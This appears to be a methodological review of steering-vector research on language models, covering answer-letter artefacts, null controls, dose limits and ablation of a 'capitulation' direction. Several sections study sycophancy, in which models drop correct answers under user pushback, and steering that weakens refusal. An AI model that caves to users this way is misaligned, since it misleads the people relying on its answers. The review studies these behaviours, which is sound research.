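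Changing the prompt weakened steering less than these results might suggest. Tan and colleagues built vectors under a standard prompt and applied them under prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, such as "You believe you are being watched by humans." Datasets that steered well under the standard prompt usually steered well under the others, with a rank correlation of 0.891 for Llama and 0.694 for Qwen. But the effect was smaller on average under the other prompts, which a rank correlation doesn't capture. Vectors also transferred less well between two prompts when the unsteered model behaved differently under them. This is a problem for anyone who wants to use steering to produce behaviour that a model rarely shows.

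Datasets that were easy to steer in one model tended to be easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.769), even though the models differ in size, architecture and training data. The failures therefore probably depend more on the behaviours and the questions than on the particular model.

### A positive mean with half the questions reversed

A letter bias can produce the pattern that Tan and colleagues found. Suppose a vector adds 0.5 logits to the behaviour's answer on every question, and also adds 2 logits to option B's lead over option A. Ten questions, half with the behaviour under each letter, then give these results:

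| Behaviour's answer | Questions | Push towards behaviour | Push from the letter | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 5 | +0.5 | +2.0 | +2.5 |
| A | 5 | +0.5 | −2.0 | −1.5 |

The mean effect is +0.5, but the effect is in the wrong direction on half the questions. If the model was undecided beforehand, steering raises the probability of the behaviour's answer from 50% to 92% on five questions and lowers it to 18% on the other five, and the steered model picks B on all ten.

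A larger test would make this vector look better. With 500 such questions, the standard error of the mean would be about 0.09 logits and the 95% interval would run from 0.32 to 0.68, so the vector would pass a preregistered minimum of 0.3 logits. A vector that moved every question by exactly 0.5 logits would have the same mean and would also pass.

A study should therefore also report the share of questions that move the wrong way, the mean for each answer letter, and how many of the model's choices change. If the study has a minimum effect size, the share of individual questions that reach it is also useful.

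At small doses, random vectors reverse half of all questions on average, because a vector and its exact opposite are equally likely to be drawn and push the model's answer to any given question in opposite directions. A steering vector that reverses a third of questions beats this baseline but is still unreliable for changing the behaviour on a particular question.

Braun and colleagues found a share of about a third when they tested Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets from the same collection. It ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. When they built the vectors from seven types of prompt, some with instructions or worked examples, the overall share stayed between 29% and 43%.

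No prompt type clearly did best, even though vectors built for the same behaviour from different prompt types had cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Since such different directions can have similar average effects, a vector's good score does not show that the model uses that direction.

### Predicting reliability from the training activations

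Braun and colleagues found two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector will work, and a researcher can compute both before steering the model.

Directional agreement is the mean cosine similarity between the steering vector and the activation difference of each contrast pair. Datasets with high agreement had larger effects and fewer reversed questions.

Averaging can hide poor agreement. Suppose each difference consists of a shared part plus independent noise perpendicular to it, and a typical difference has a cosine of only 0.2 with the shared part. The average of n such differences has a cosine of about

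1 / √(1 + 24/n)

with the shared part, which is 0.90 for 100 pairs and 0.96 for 250. The vector looks stable even though few of the examples point in its direction. In a master's thesis that extends the joint paper, Braun found that vectors for the more steerable datasets generally needed fewer pairs to become stable.

The other predictor is how well the vector's direction separates the two groups of activations. Braun and colleagues projected each activation onto the line through the two group means and computed

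d′ = distance between the means / √(average of the two variances)

If both groups are normally distributed, with means at −1 and 1, a standard deviation of 0.5 gives a d′ of 4 and an AUROC of 0.998, so the groups barely overlap. A standard deviation of 2 gives a d′ of 1 and an AUROC of 0.76. Higher d′ was associated with larger effects and fewer reversals. Braun's thesis also illustrates groups that overlap along this line but can be separated well by another straight boundary. In that case, a property can be easy to decode even though the mean difference makes a poor steering vector.

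Braun and colleagues attribute unreliable steering to the fact that a single straight direction is often a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour. The evidence fits this explanation, but it consists of correlations across datasets in one model. They also mention the possibility that a consistent direction exists but the examples failed to bring it out.

Neither predictor shows that the vector has the intended meaning. A confound present in every pair would raise both agreement and separation, making the vector look more reliable.

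### Choosing a dose under a limit on damage

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) used a stricter procedure than most earlier tests of contrastive vectors. Raj looked for the strongest steering that leaves a model's other abilities nearly intact, studying seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination, in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters.

For each behaviour, Raj built a vector at every layer and used validation questions to pick the layer with the largest effects in both directions. Raj then tried four doses in each direction and measured accuracy on three benchmarks of general knowledge, science and common sense. Raj allowed a dose only if the lower confidence bound on the change in accuracy stayed above a set limit on all three benchmarks. The limits were losses of 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Raj then chose the allowed dose with the largest behavioural gain.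 If no dose was both useful and allowed, Raj applied no steering.

This gave 109 different combinations of vector, layer and nonzero dose, which Raj calls operating points. Raj froze them, then scored them on new behavioural and benchmark questions, and did not replace any that failed.

Steering raised the probability of the intended answer, counting only the two options, by a mean of 0.125 on the validation questions and 0.124 on the held-out questions (95% interval 0.105 to 0.144). The two means are nearly equal, so selection bias was small here, probably because Raj chose among few doses and the gains were large compared with the noise. The interval deserves some caution because the 109 points come from only 28 vectors and so are not independent.

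The limits on damage held up less well:

| Allowed loss (points) | Nonzero operating points | Passed both held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

At the 1-point limit, 23 of the 24 settings kept their behavioural effect, but only 9 passed the benchmark test. Raj acknowledges that many of these failures may be noise. Suppose steering changes whether the model is right on 4% of 1,500 questions, with as many gains as losses. The lower end of the 95% interval is then about 1 point below the estimate, so a setting that does no harm would fail the 1-point limit about half the time on a single benchmark.

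The behavioural test was much easier to pass, because Raj required only that the lower bound exceed zero and set no minimum effect size. Raj used the same standard to test sycophancy vectors built on one subject and applied to another. One of these vectors raised the probability of the sycophantic answer by 0.012 (interval 0.009 to 0.017). Raj counted the result as supported, although a change of about one percentage point would matter in few applications.

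### What three kinds of null vector rule out

Raj compared each operating point with 20 null vectors from each of three families. Null vectors are control vectors built to have no systematic connection to the behaviour. The last column of the table pools Raj's results for the four models.

| Null family | What it shares with the real vector | Explanation it rules out | Points where the real vector beat the null's 97.5th percentile |
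|---|---|---|---|
| Matched norm | Length and dose | Any push of this size has the effect | 96% |
| Shuffled labels | Examples, method of construction, length and dose | Any vector built from these examples has the effect | 72.5% |
| Matched disruption | Average change in output on unrelated prompts | Any equally disruptive push has the effect | 84% |

The mean gain was below 0.005 in all three families, compared with 0.124 for the real vectors.

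The matched-norm vectors point in random directions and may be too weak a comparison, because a model can be insensitive to most directions and very sensitive to a few. To address this, Raj made the matched-disruption vectors by scaling each random vector until it changed the model's next-token probabilities as much as the real vector did, to within 10%. Raj measured the change on 48 prompts about the six other behaviours, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The scaling succeeded for 94.7% of the vectors overall but only 82% in Mistral.

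To make a shuffled-label vector, Raj swapped the two members of each contrast pair with probability one half, averaged the differences as usual, and rescaled the result. This removes the consistent link to the behaviour, but some of the behaviour's direction survives by chance. In the earlier example, where single differences had a cosine of 0.2 with their shared part, a typical shuffled vector also has a cosine of about 0.2 with that part, either towards the behaviour or away from it, compared with 0.016 for a typical random vector in 4,096 dimensions. Shuffled vectors therefore cancel out on average but vary widely, which probably explains why the real vector beat their upper tail less often.

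Twenty null vectors are too few to locate that tail precisely. A real vector with no special effect would be like a twenty-first draw, so it would exceed all 20 null vectors one time in 21, or 4.8% of the time. The 97.5th percentile of 20 values normally falls between the largest and the second largest, so such a vector would exceed it between 5% and 10% of the time instead of the nominal 2.5%. Over 109 operating points, that is 5 to 10 false successes. A 2.5% test needs at least 39 null vectors, and far more if the study also corrects for making 109 comparisons. Raj therefore treats these percentages as descriptive. The difference in means is much more convincing than the result for any single operating point.

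None of the three families rules out an effect of the answer format. If the behaviour usually appeared under the same answer letter in the examples used to build the vector, shuffling the labels would have removed the link to that letter as well as the link to the behaviour. The real vector could then outperform the shuffled ones because it promotes that letter.

### Damage outside the protected benchmarks

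Raj also tested two abilities that had not been used to choose the doses, keeping the operating points from the 3-point limit. Accuracy on school mathematics problems fell by 10.24 points on average. Perplexity on Wikipedia text, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, rose by 6.63%, and the increases were larger with stronger steering.

The mathematics test had only 64 problems, too few to measure the loss well at a single operating point. Of the 56 intervals, 14 excluded zero, all in the direction of a loss, and the rest included it. The average loss was 10 points, so it is implausible that steering usually does no harm to mathematics, even though most intervals included zero. Protecting three multiple-choice benchmarks evidently does not protect an ability that requires several steps of written work.

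### Reassigning the answer letters

In August 2026, Gao and colleagues tested the answer format directly. They mainly used NormBank, a dataset in which the same behaviour can be taboo, normal or expected depending on the context. Cooking on a boat, for example, is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. They built vectors meant to move a model from one of these judgements to another, always with A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected. They then kept the vector, layer and dose fixed and gave the model the same held-out items with the letters reassigned.

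Suppose researchers build a vector to move the model from "taboo" to "expected", then test it with new options: A for expected, B for taboo and C for normal. A should become more likely relative to B if the vector works through meaning, but if it works through the answer letters used to build it, C should become more likely relative to A, even though C now means "normal".

Gao and colleagues measured how much steering changed the log-likelihood of the target answer relative to the starting answer. With the original letters, steering increased this margin by 4.63 after subtracting the effect of random vectors, which multiplies the odds by about 100. Under the five other assignments of letters to answers, the margin between the original letters still rose by 3.00 to 4.13. The margin between the intended meanings changed by −0.97 to 2.18, always less than the margin between the letters.

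They also reported standardised effects for four ways of writing the answers. For each test pair, they subtracted the effect of a random vector from the effect of the real one. They divided the mean of these differences by their standard deviation across pairs, then averaged over five random vectors and 12 combinations of model and contrast.

| How the model must answer | Answer that means "expected" | Standardised effect towards the intended meaning |
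|---|---|---|
| Original letters | C | 4.94 |
| Reversed letters | A | −0.00 |
| The label itself | "expected" | 5.49 |
| Invented codewords | "wug" | 4.71 |

A value of 4.94 means that the average shift is about five times its standard deviation across pairs. The index measures the shift's consistency rather than its size, so an average shift of only 0.05 would score 5 if the standard deviation were 0.01. Gao and colleagues warn that the index is not a Cohen effect size for a population, so it is not comparable with the standardised effects common in psychology and does not show whether an effect exceeds a practical minimum.

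With the letters reversed, the vector still raised the margin between the original letters by 3.19. The intended meaning gained in roughly half of the 12 combinations and lost in the rest, so its average change was zero.

The result for written labels suggests that the vector also carries some of the intended meaning, since it favoured "expected" even without answer letters. The result for codewords is harder to interpret because the key that defined them listed taboo, normal and expected in the same order as the original options, so order could have contributed.

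Gao and colleagues tested what "following the letter" means across 108 conditions, varying which meaning each symbol had, the order of the rows and the set of symbols. The effect depended more on a symbol's place in its own sequence than on its row on the page. A vector that favoured C also favoured Z among X, Y and Z, and 3 among 1, 2 and 3, though less strongly. In Mistral, the average effect fell from 4.68 with A, B and C to 0.97 with X, Y and Z and 0.32 with numbers.

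Qwen was an exception in these 108 conditions: its effects followed meaning more than letters (2.20 against 1.55), while those in the other three models did the opposite. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the combined effects also followed letters more, but Qwen's again followed meaning more. On Social Chemistry 101, where models judge actions as bad, ok or good, the average effect followed meaning under all five reassignments. The artefact depends on the model and the task, so researchers have to test for it each time.

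### Where the letter effect comes from, and a partial remedy

The letter effect came from activations at the end of the prompt, after the model had processed the options. When Gao and colleagues instead built the vector from activations at the end of the scenario, before the options appeared, the effect on the letters fell by 98%. The effect on the intended meaning was already small and also fell, from 0.017 to 0.007 on the probability scale they used for this comparison. Using earlier activations therefore removed almost all of the artefact but did not produce a vector that worked through meaning.

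They also identified the directions in activation space to which the choice between letters was most sensitive. The part of the steering vector along these directions made up 15.4% of its squared length but kept 96.3% of the letter effect, while the remaining 84.6% kept only 1.0%.

When Gao and colleagues averaged vectors from all six letter assignments, all four models shifted towards meaning, although Mistral still favoured letters slightly. The averaged vector had a much smaller effect with the original letters (1.26 instead of 4.62) and a larger one when the model answered in words (3.91 instead of 2.85). The gain with written answers is the more persuasive evidence, because the researchers had used all six letter assignments to build the vector.

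The NormBank result may not fully apply to other work. Its vectors came from examples with fixed letters, which makes the confound more likely, whereas the original contrastive datasets mix the letters. When Gao and colleagues swapped A and B for the published hallucination and refusal vectors, the effects were 0.94 to 1.10 times as large as before. Mixing the letters therefore seems to keep the average effect from depending much on the letters in these cases. However, Tan and colleagues found that a vector can still work better on questions with one letter than on questions with the other.

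### Fresh questions in a familiar format

The original NormBank result would have passed most of the checks that steering studies use. The test items shared no combination of setting and behaviour with the construction data. Gao and colleagues fixed the layer and dose in advance and subtracted the effect of random vectors. The interval was narrow, from 4.59 to 4.67, and every test pair moved in the intended direction. But every item used the same assignment of answer letters, so all 1,536 test pairs shared the artefact. Testing more pairs with that assignment would only have measured the artefact more precisely.

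Researchers can enlarge that sample by holding out whole formats, such as new letter assignments, written labels or free text. Published vectors often behave differently in free text, the format least like multiple choice. For the two Llama 2 models that Gao and colleagues tested, the refusal vector raised the multiple-choice margin by 2.80 and 3.76, but changed refusal in written responses by −0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, with an interval from −0.54 to 0.18. The sycophancy vector slightly lowered the multiple-choice margin but raised sycophancy in written responses by 1.11 points.

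Raj found a similar mismatch on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering towards refusal gave a mean refusal score of 2.51, slightly below the unsteered 2.62. Steering towards hallucination and steering against it both raised the hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08. Only sycophancy moved as intended in both directions, falling from 2.29 to 1.35 when steered against and rising to 2.77 when steered towards.

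The free-text tests also revealed damage that cannot be seen in a single answer letter. When Llama 3.1 was steered against refusal, its responses to 7 of 24 prompts were still unfinished at the 4,096-token limit. Raj removed these prompts from the comparison before judging, so the refusal scores omit some of the cases that steering damaged most.

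## A direction for giving in to pushback, tested in eight models

Models often show sycophancy by changing a correct answer when the user objects, which a single multiple-choice question cannot capture. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, looked for a direction behind this behaviour in two models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and found none that a probe could read well.

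Two months later, in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, they extended the search to eight models and ablated the direction in three. Ablation reduced the rate at which one model changed correct answers by 4.8 percentage points and had no clear effect in the other two. They conclude that a probe's quality predicts whether its direction matters causally. The evidence is fairly good for an effect in the one model but thin for the general conclusion.

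### Questions, objections and outcomes

The test uses 568 trivia questions with short answers. The model answers from memory, the user objects, and the model answers again. The objections are of four types: simple doubt ("I don't think that's right. Are you sure?"), a claim of expertise, an emotional appeal, and an appeal to what other people think. Each type has five wordings, assigned to questions by a fixed rule so that all models receive the same objections.

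A language model judges which final answer the second response gives. When the first answer was correct, the tested model can keep it, flip to a wrong answer, or abandon it without giving another. The main measure is the flip rate, the share of initially correct answers that turn into wrong ones.

Another fixed rule assigns each question to an extraction set or a held-out set. Aamir and Bin Adil fitted the directions on the extraction set and ran the ablations on the held-out set.

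### Fitting a direction within questions

Models probably give in more readily on obscure questions, so a direction computed by comparing all flips with all holds could separate obscure questions from familiar ones. To avoid this, Aamir and Bin Adil used only questions on which the model flipped under some objections and held under others. They recorded the residual stream at the last token before the second answer. For each question, they subtracted the average activation for holds from the average for flips, then averaged these differences across questions.

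They scored the direction by leaving out one question at a time, fitting on the others, and ranking the responses to the omitted question. This reveals overfitting, which occurred in a pilot from Aamir and Bin Adil's earlier study. With 52 responses to 13 questions, the pilot's direction had an AUROC of 0.81 on the responses used to fit it but only 0.53 on omitted questions. Each activation had 1,536 coordinates, so it was easy to find a direction that separated those 52 examples whatever their labels.

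Aamir and Bin Adil ran two further checks on each score. For the null, they shuffled the flip and hold labels within each question 20 times and repeated the whole procedure. For the positive control, they fitted a direction separating conversations with an objection from those without one, which reached an AUROC of 1.000 in all eight models. The control shows that the procedure works, but not that it would find a faint signal, because an extra message in the conversation is very easy to detect.

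### A minimum for decodability

The preregistered gate requires an AUROC of at least 0.70 that also exceeds the shuffled-label mean by more than two standard deviations. Aamir and Bin Adil obtained these results at each model's best layer:

| Model | Questions with both outcomes | AUROC | Shuffled-label threshold | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 0.5B | 17 | 0.678 | 0.686 | Fail |
| Qwen 1.5B | 61 | 0.632 | 0.580 | Fail |
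| Qwen 3B | 66 | 0.617 | 0.572 | Fail |
| Qwen 7B | 75 | 0.778 | 0.574 | Pass |
| Qwen 14B | 61 | 0.720 | 0.618 | Pass |
| Llama 1B | 84 | 0.569 | 0.559 | Fail |
| Llama 3B | 84 | 0.655 | 0.603 | Fail |
| Llama 8B | 84 | 0.710 | 0.602 | Pass |

Seven of the eight directions beat the shuffled labels, but only three of those also reach the 0.70 minimum. With a significance test alone, four weak directions would have passed.

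However, this minimum applies only to decodability, not to how much behaviour changes when the direction is removed. For the ablations, Aamir and Bin Adil checked only whether the interval excluded zero.

The AUROCs are also less certain than three decimal places suggest. They have no confidence intervals, and taking the best layer probably raises them a little. Llama 8B has at most 336 responses (84 questions with four responses each), so the standard error is roughly 0.03 even if the responses are independent. A score of 0.710 could easily have been below 0.70. The gap of 0.068 between Llama 8B and Qwen 7B has a standard error of about 0.04, so the ranking of these two directions is uncertain too.

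### Three ablations

Aamir and Bin Adil ablated the direction by removing it from the residual stream at every layer. They compared each ablated run with an unablated run in the same software, using only questions the model initially answered correctly in both runs. They calculated the intervals by resampling whole questions, because the four responses to a question are related.

| Model | AUROC | Questions | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Change in points (95% interval) |
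|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 0.632 | 97 | 24.0% | 21.9% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama 8B | 0.710 | 177 | 21.2% | 22.6% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen 7B | 0.778 | 150 | 17.8% | 13.0% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

In Qwen 7B, flips fell from about 107 to 78 in 600 responses, a 27% relative reduction. Abandoned answers also fell slightly, from 2.0% to 1.5%, so the model kept more of its correct answers instead of just withdrawing them. Nearly three quarters of the flips remained, so even in this model the direction accounts for a limited part of the behaviour.

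Aamir and Bin Adil treat the other two results, from the direction that failed the gate and the one that barely passed, as showing no effect. On that reading, only the direction that passed comfortably changed behaviour.

### Significant in one model, not significant in another

This reading should compare the effects directly, rather than whether each one is statistically significant. Gelman (2005), in *The difference between “statistically significant” and “not statistically significant”*, gives an example of the error. An effect of 25 with a standard error of 10 is significant, and an effect of 10 with the same standard error is not. But the difference between them is 15, with a standard error of 14.1, which is compatible with no difference.

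The two Qwen models are in the same position. Their intervals imply standard errors of about 1.8 points for Qwen 7B and 2.0 for Qwen 1.5B. The reductions differ by 2.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is

√(1.8² + 2.0²) ≈ 2.7

The 95% interval for the difference runs from about −2.6 to 8.0 points. The direction that failed the gate may therefore matter as much as the one that passed. Detecting a true difference of 2.7 points with 80% power would take about eight times as many questions in each model.

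Qwen 7B and Llama 8B do differ clearly, by 6.2 points with a standard error of about 2.5 (an interval from 1.3 to 11.1). But the models come from different companies and were trained differently, so the gap may be unrelated to their AUROCs.

The estimated reductions in flips also do not follow the order of probe quality. Qwen 1.5B has the lowest AUROC of the three models but the second-largest reduction. The pattern fits only if both non-significant results are counted as zero. Even a perfect match would be weak evidence, because three models would fall into the predicted order by chance one time in six.

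Qwen 14B should have provided a fourth result, because it passed the gate and the preregistered plan required ablation for any model that passed. Aamir and Bin Adil postponed that run under a spending limit that was also in the plan. They expect no effect because the model's AUROC of 0.720 is close to the passing threshold, so the run would be a useful test of their claim.

Evidence from other models also counts against a general rule. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, studied the same behaviour in Gemma 3 4B. Their best probe on the residual stream was 99.6% accurate, but steering along a residual-stream probe direction gave a flip rate of 41.2%, compared with 40.7% without steering. The comparison with Aamir and Bin Adil is imperfect because Genadi and colleagues added a vector rather than removing one, and because their examples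 included the model's second answer, which may have made probing easier.

### How large a reduction would count

The study has no minimum effect size for the change in flips. Applying three possible minimums to the published intervals gives different verdicts:

| Minimum reduction (points) | Qwen 7B | Qwen 1.5B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Passes | Undetermined | Undetermined |
| 3 | Real, but may be too small | Undetermined | Too small, and possibly zero |
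| 10 | Real but too small | Too small, and possibly zero | Too small, and possibly zero |

Qwen 7B barely meets the 1-point minimum, since its interval begins at a reduction of 1.2 points. If the true reduction is 4.8 points, a study would need about 940 questions instead of 150 for an 80% chance of showing that it exceeds 3 points. With a minimum of 10 points, all three models give the same result, since none of the ablations has an effect that large.

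The right minimum depends on the claim. One point is enough to show that Qwen 7B makes some use of the direction. A ten-point minimum would require removing more than half of this model's flips, which is reasonable if someone presents the direction as the main mechanism or as a remedy. Aamir and Bin Adil claim only that the direction is causally implicated in this one model.

### What the direction might represent

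Fitting within questions removed one confound but created another. Each question received only one objection of each type, so whenever a model gave in to one objection and resisted another on the same question, the two objections were of different types. The direction could therefore partly reflect the type of objection, such as simple doubt versus an emotional appeal.

The flip rates can be used to estimate how well a probe would do if it recognised only the type of objection. In Qwen 7B, exactly one of these two types caused a flip on 64 questions, and on 49 of them (77%) it was simple doubt, so the probe would rank the flip correctly on 77% of these questions. In Llama 8B, where emotional appeals are more effective, it would do so on 70%. The directions for Qwen 7B and Llama 8B have AUROCs of 0.778 and 0.710, respectively.

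The similarity between the percentages and the AUROCs extends beyond two models, although they are different measures and only the AUROCs cover all four types. The two have a rank correlation of 0.86 across seven models, excluding Qwen 0.5B, which had only 17 usable questions. This correlation is post hoc and based on few models, but it is a reason to take the confound seriously.

Aamir and Bin Adil found that 57% of attention heads in the first layer of Qwen 7B beat their own shuffled-label thresholds at separating flips from holds, compared with 25% in the middle third. Heads in the first layer have barely begun to process the text, so they are more likely to be detecting the wording than a coming change of answer.

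As a check, they fitted a separate direction within each type of objection. These directions were all somewhat similar, with cosine similarities from 0.10 to 0.50 in Qwen 7B. The main direction therefore probably doesn't just detect the type of objection, though that could still be part of what it captures. Asking each question with several wordings of the same type of objection would allow a cleaner comparison.

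Aamir and Bin Adil also did not ablate a random or unrelated direction in Qwen 7B, two controls that would narrow down what the ablation result means. They use the Qwen 1.5B result as a negative control, arguing that ablation does not disturb models in some general way, but that result came from a different direction in a different model. General disturbance can affect this behaviour. When Genadi and colleagues added random vectors to Llama 3.2 3B, the flip rate fell from 51.7% to 42.7% or 44.7%, depending on where they added them. Removing a random direction is usually a gentler intervention than adding a vector, so the effect in Qwen 7B may well survive such a control.

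The paper also doesn't report whether the ablated model still accepts valid corrections. Before ablation, Qwen 7B corrected 19.4% of its initially wrong answers when users objected, about the same as its flip rate. If ablation just makes the model less likely to change any answer, right or wrong, it will lose some of those corrections. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) found a similar side effect in Llama 3 8B, where a vector that reduced sycophantic agreement also cut agreement with true statements by 20%.

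The lack of an effect in Llama 8B is also ambiguous, because other directions may carry the same information. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) reproduced up to 98% of one sycophantic style by adding a few directions, but removing those directions caused less than 7% of the disruption caused by erasing the whole layer. Aamir and Bin Adil did not try adding their direction.

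### Labels that change with the arithmetic

Several technical choices in this study changed the results as much as the ablation did. Many researchers store activations as 16-bit numbers to save memory. When Aamir and Bin Adil compared two 16-bit formats with the more precise 32-bit format, 10% to 12% of the judge's labels changed. They had required at least 95% agreement, so they ran everything in 32-bit precision.

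A small rounding difference can change the next token when two candidates are almost tied, and the rest of the response then continues from that different token. This happens even with greedy decoding, in which the model always chooses the highest-scoring token. *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (Du, Khan and colleagues, 2026) compared two 16-bit formats and found different outputs for 49% to 100% of prompts, depending on the model and task.

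Many label changes cancel out, so a rate shifts by less than the share of labels that changed. In one test by Du and colleagues, 19 of 100 answers changed between correct and incorrect, 9 in one direction and 10 in the other, so accuracy moved by one point. If 11% of the 600 responses in the Qwen 7B ablation changed at random, the flip rate would typically move by about 1.4 points. Random changes are therefore unlikely to produce an effect of 4.8 points, but they could determine whether a result clears a 3-point minimum.

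Using the same precision does not always make two runs comparable. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) varied the type and number of processors and the number of prompts processed together. In one 16-bit format, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B had a standard deviation of 0.8 to 1.7 points across these settings, depending on the benchmark. In 32-bit precision, the variation almost disappeared. Both arms of a steering experiment should therefore use the same processors and process the same number of prompts together.

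### Wrong answers, withdrawn answers and the judge

Counting abandoned answers together with flips can reverse a comparison. In Qwen 1.5B, simple doubt caused more flips than emotional appeals did. Only one of the two caused a flip on 52 questions, and on 37 of those it was simple doubt. When Aamir and Bin Adil also counted abandoned answers, emotional appeals had the larger effect, with an odds ratio of 1.47, but this reversed result was not significant (p = 0.079).

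Three of the five wordings produced abandonment rates of 25% to 30%, compared with 0.9% for the original wording, but many of the apparent abandonments were objections to the premise. For example, a model might reply that it has no friends when told that its friends disagreed. A second round of judging classified 50% to 99% of the abandonment verdicts, depending on the model, as objections of this kind.

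One of the earlier study's main findings also came from the wording of the pushback. With one sentence per type of pushback, emotional appeals were more effective than simple doubt at making Llama 1B give in on 32 questions and less effective on 8. With five wordings per type, they were more effective on 30 questions and less effective on 35.

The grading method matters even more. Aamir and Bin Adil had found that searching responses for the correct answer undercounted capitulation by 18 to 24 points, because models often repeat the correct answer while retracting it. The language-model judge handles these cases better, but it agreed with a human reader on only 81% of 200 responses. The reader was one of the two researchers, and all the responses came from the smallest Qwen and Llama models used in the earlier study.

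In that sample, the judge marked 14 of 92 correct answers (15%) as wrong. At the same error rate on Qwen 7B, judge errors alone would produce a flip rate of about 15%, above the 13.0% measured after ablation. The judge must therefore be more accurate on Qwen 7B than on the sample, but nobody has measured how accurate. Errors that are equally common with and without ablation would tend to hide an effect. If ablation changes the style of the responses, the judge's error rate could change too and create a false effect.

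### Repetition loops in Llama 8B

Ablation requires hooked generation, which uses software that can intervene while the model runs. Under hooked generation, Llama 8B got stuck repeating itself in 13% of responses, compared with under 1% in the software used for the main behavioural tests. The problem affected 94 responses in each arm, so it should not favour either one, but it means the ablation tested a model that was not behaving normally.

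The comparison with Qwen 7B also depends on whether unusable responses are counted. Excluding abandoned answers changes the Llama 8B result from +1.4 points to +0.4 and widens its interval to between −3.8 and +4.7. The gap between the two models then shrinks from 6.2 points to 5.2, and its standard error rises to about 2.8. The 95% interval for the gap now includes zero, so none of the differences among the three ablations is clear.

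## Sign errors in mathematics: the same test in five models

A plus or minus sign in a calculation is much easier to score than whether a model has given in to a user, because a judge has to decide the latter and sometimes gets it wrong. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* uses such signs to test one direction in five models: Gemma 3 27B, Mistral Small 24B, Phi-4 14B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Steering changed many wrong signs in four models and almost none in Phi-4.

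### One wrong sign in a correct calculation

In one case, Qwen had to find the determinant of a 4×4 matrix, a single number calculated from the 16 entries. It expanded the determinant into four terms and added them up:

345 − 160 + 120 + 18 = 323

The third term is −4 × 30, and the expansion rule puts a plus in front of it. Qwen wrote a minus, which turned −120 into +120. With a plus, the same sum gives the correct answer, 83.

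The second task is integration by parts, which uses the formula ∫u dv = uv − ∫v du, often several times in one problem. A second application puts a minus inside a bracket that already has a minus in front of it. For example, −2(xeˣ − eˣ) should become −2xeˣ + 2eˣ, but a model may write −2xeˣ − 2eˣ.

Sign errors are common. In *LinAlg-Bench*, Agarwal, Rajbhar and Tariq J. (2026) traced 1,156 failures by ten models on matrix problems back to the first mistake. A wrong sign on an otherwise correct number accounted for 33% of failures with 3×3 matrices. The share fell to 17% with 5×5 matrices, where models more often gave up or invented an answer.

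For the steering study, the same three researchers had each model solve between 675 and 4,050 determinants and 1,294 integrals. Language-model judges kept a wrong answer only if its first wrong value had the right size and the wrong sign, and a person decided ambiguous cases. This left 1,528 errors, about two thirds of them wrong minus signs. The researchers added 1,725 correct solutions, each with a sign at the same kind of step.

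The researchers used 1,000 of these 3,253 cases for development (the discovery set) and held out the other 2,253. The two sets came from separate batches of problems, and the researchers dropped any held-out problem that also appeared in the discovery set. The same generators produced both batches, so the held-out problems are new but of a familiar kind.

### Replaying the solution up to the sign

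In the steering tests, the researchers fed each model its own earlier solution up to the token before the sign, rather than having it solve the problem again. They intervened only at that token and compared the logits of the two signs. The lead is the logit of the sign the model originally wrote minus the logit of the other sign. A flip means that steering pushed the lead below zero.

The researchers built the direction from the model's output matrix rather than from contrast pairs. A language model's last step multiplies the residual stream by this matrix, which has one row for each possible next token. They subtracted the row for "+" from the row for "−", applied the model's final rescaling, and set the result's length to one. Moving the final activation along this direction favours minus over plus, but the direction contains no information about which signs are wrong.

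They then changed the output m of the MLP at two late layers in each model:

m ← m − α(m·u)u

A dose α of 1 is an ordinary ablation of that output. A dose of 3, the highest in the main tests, reverses the component and doubles its size. If the MLP's output has a component of 5 towards minus, this dose turns it into 10 towards plus.

### Pass marks in practice

For each model, the researchers preregistered the layers, the recipe for the direction and six predictions in git, a version-control system, and stored the held-out cases with them. The predictions covered where in the network the sign is decided, which layers push towards it, and what happens when someone removes or reverses that push. Four of them show how the scoring worked:

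| Prediction | Pass mark | Held-out result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: steering flips errors | At least 5% flip at dose 3, with little effect from a random direction | 18 of 66 (27%), random effect near zero | Pass |
| Phi-4: steering flips almost nothing | At most 10% flip at dose 3 | 6 of 145 (4%) | Pass |
| Gemma: ablating several layers together weakens the written sign | Lead falls by at least 1.5 logits, and at least 30% of cases beat random sets of layers | 1.2 logits, 26% of cases | Near-miss |
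| Qwen: minus cases lie lower than plus cases along the direction at layers 75 and 78 | Order holds at both layers | Order reversed at both | Miss |

Of 29 scored predictions, 23 passed, five were near-misses and one was a clear miss. The researchers kept the Qwen miss even though the predicted order appeared at layer 79. A thirtieth prediction had no pass mark because they withdrew it before taking any measurements.

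The first two passes in the table also meet the stricter interval rule. Gemma's 95% interval runs from about 18% to 39%, well above the 5% minimum. Phi-4's runs from about 2% to 9%, entirely below its 10% limit, which is evidence that the effect is small and not just a failure to detect one.

Other pass marks were much less demanding. For steering in Qwen and Llama, the lead had to fall further with each dose while a random direction did almost nothing. There was no minimum flip rate, so either model could have passed without any flips. Llama's steering test on determinants was exploratory because the researchers added it after the freeze.

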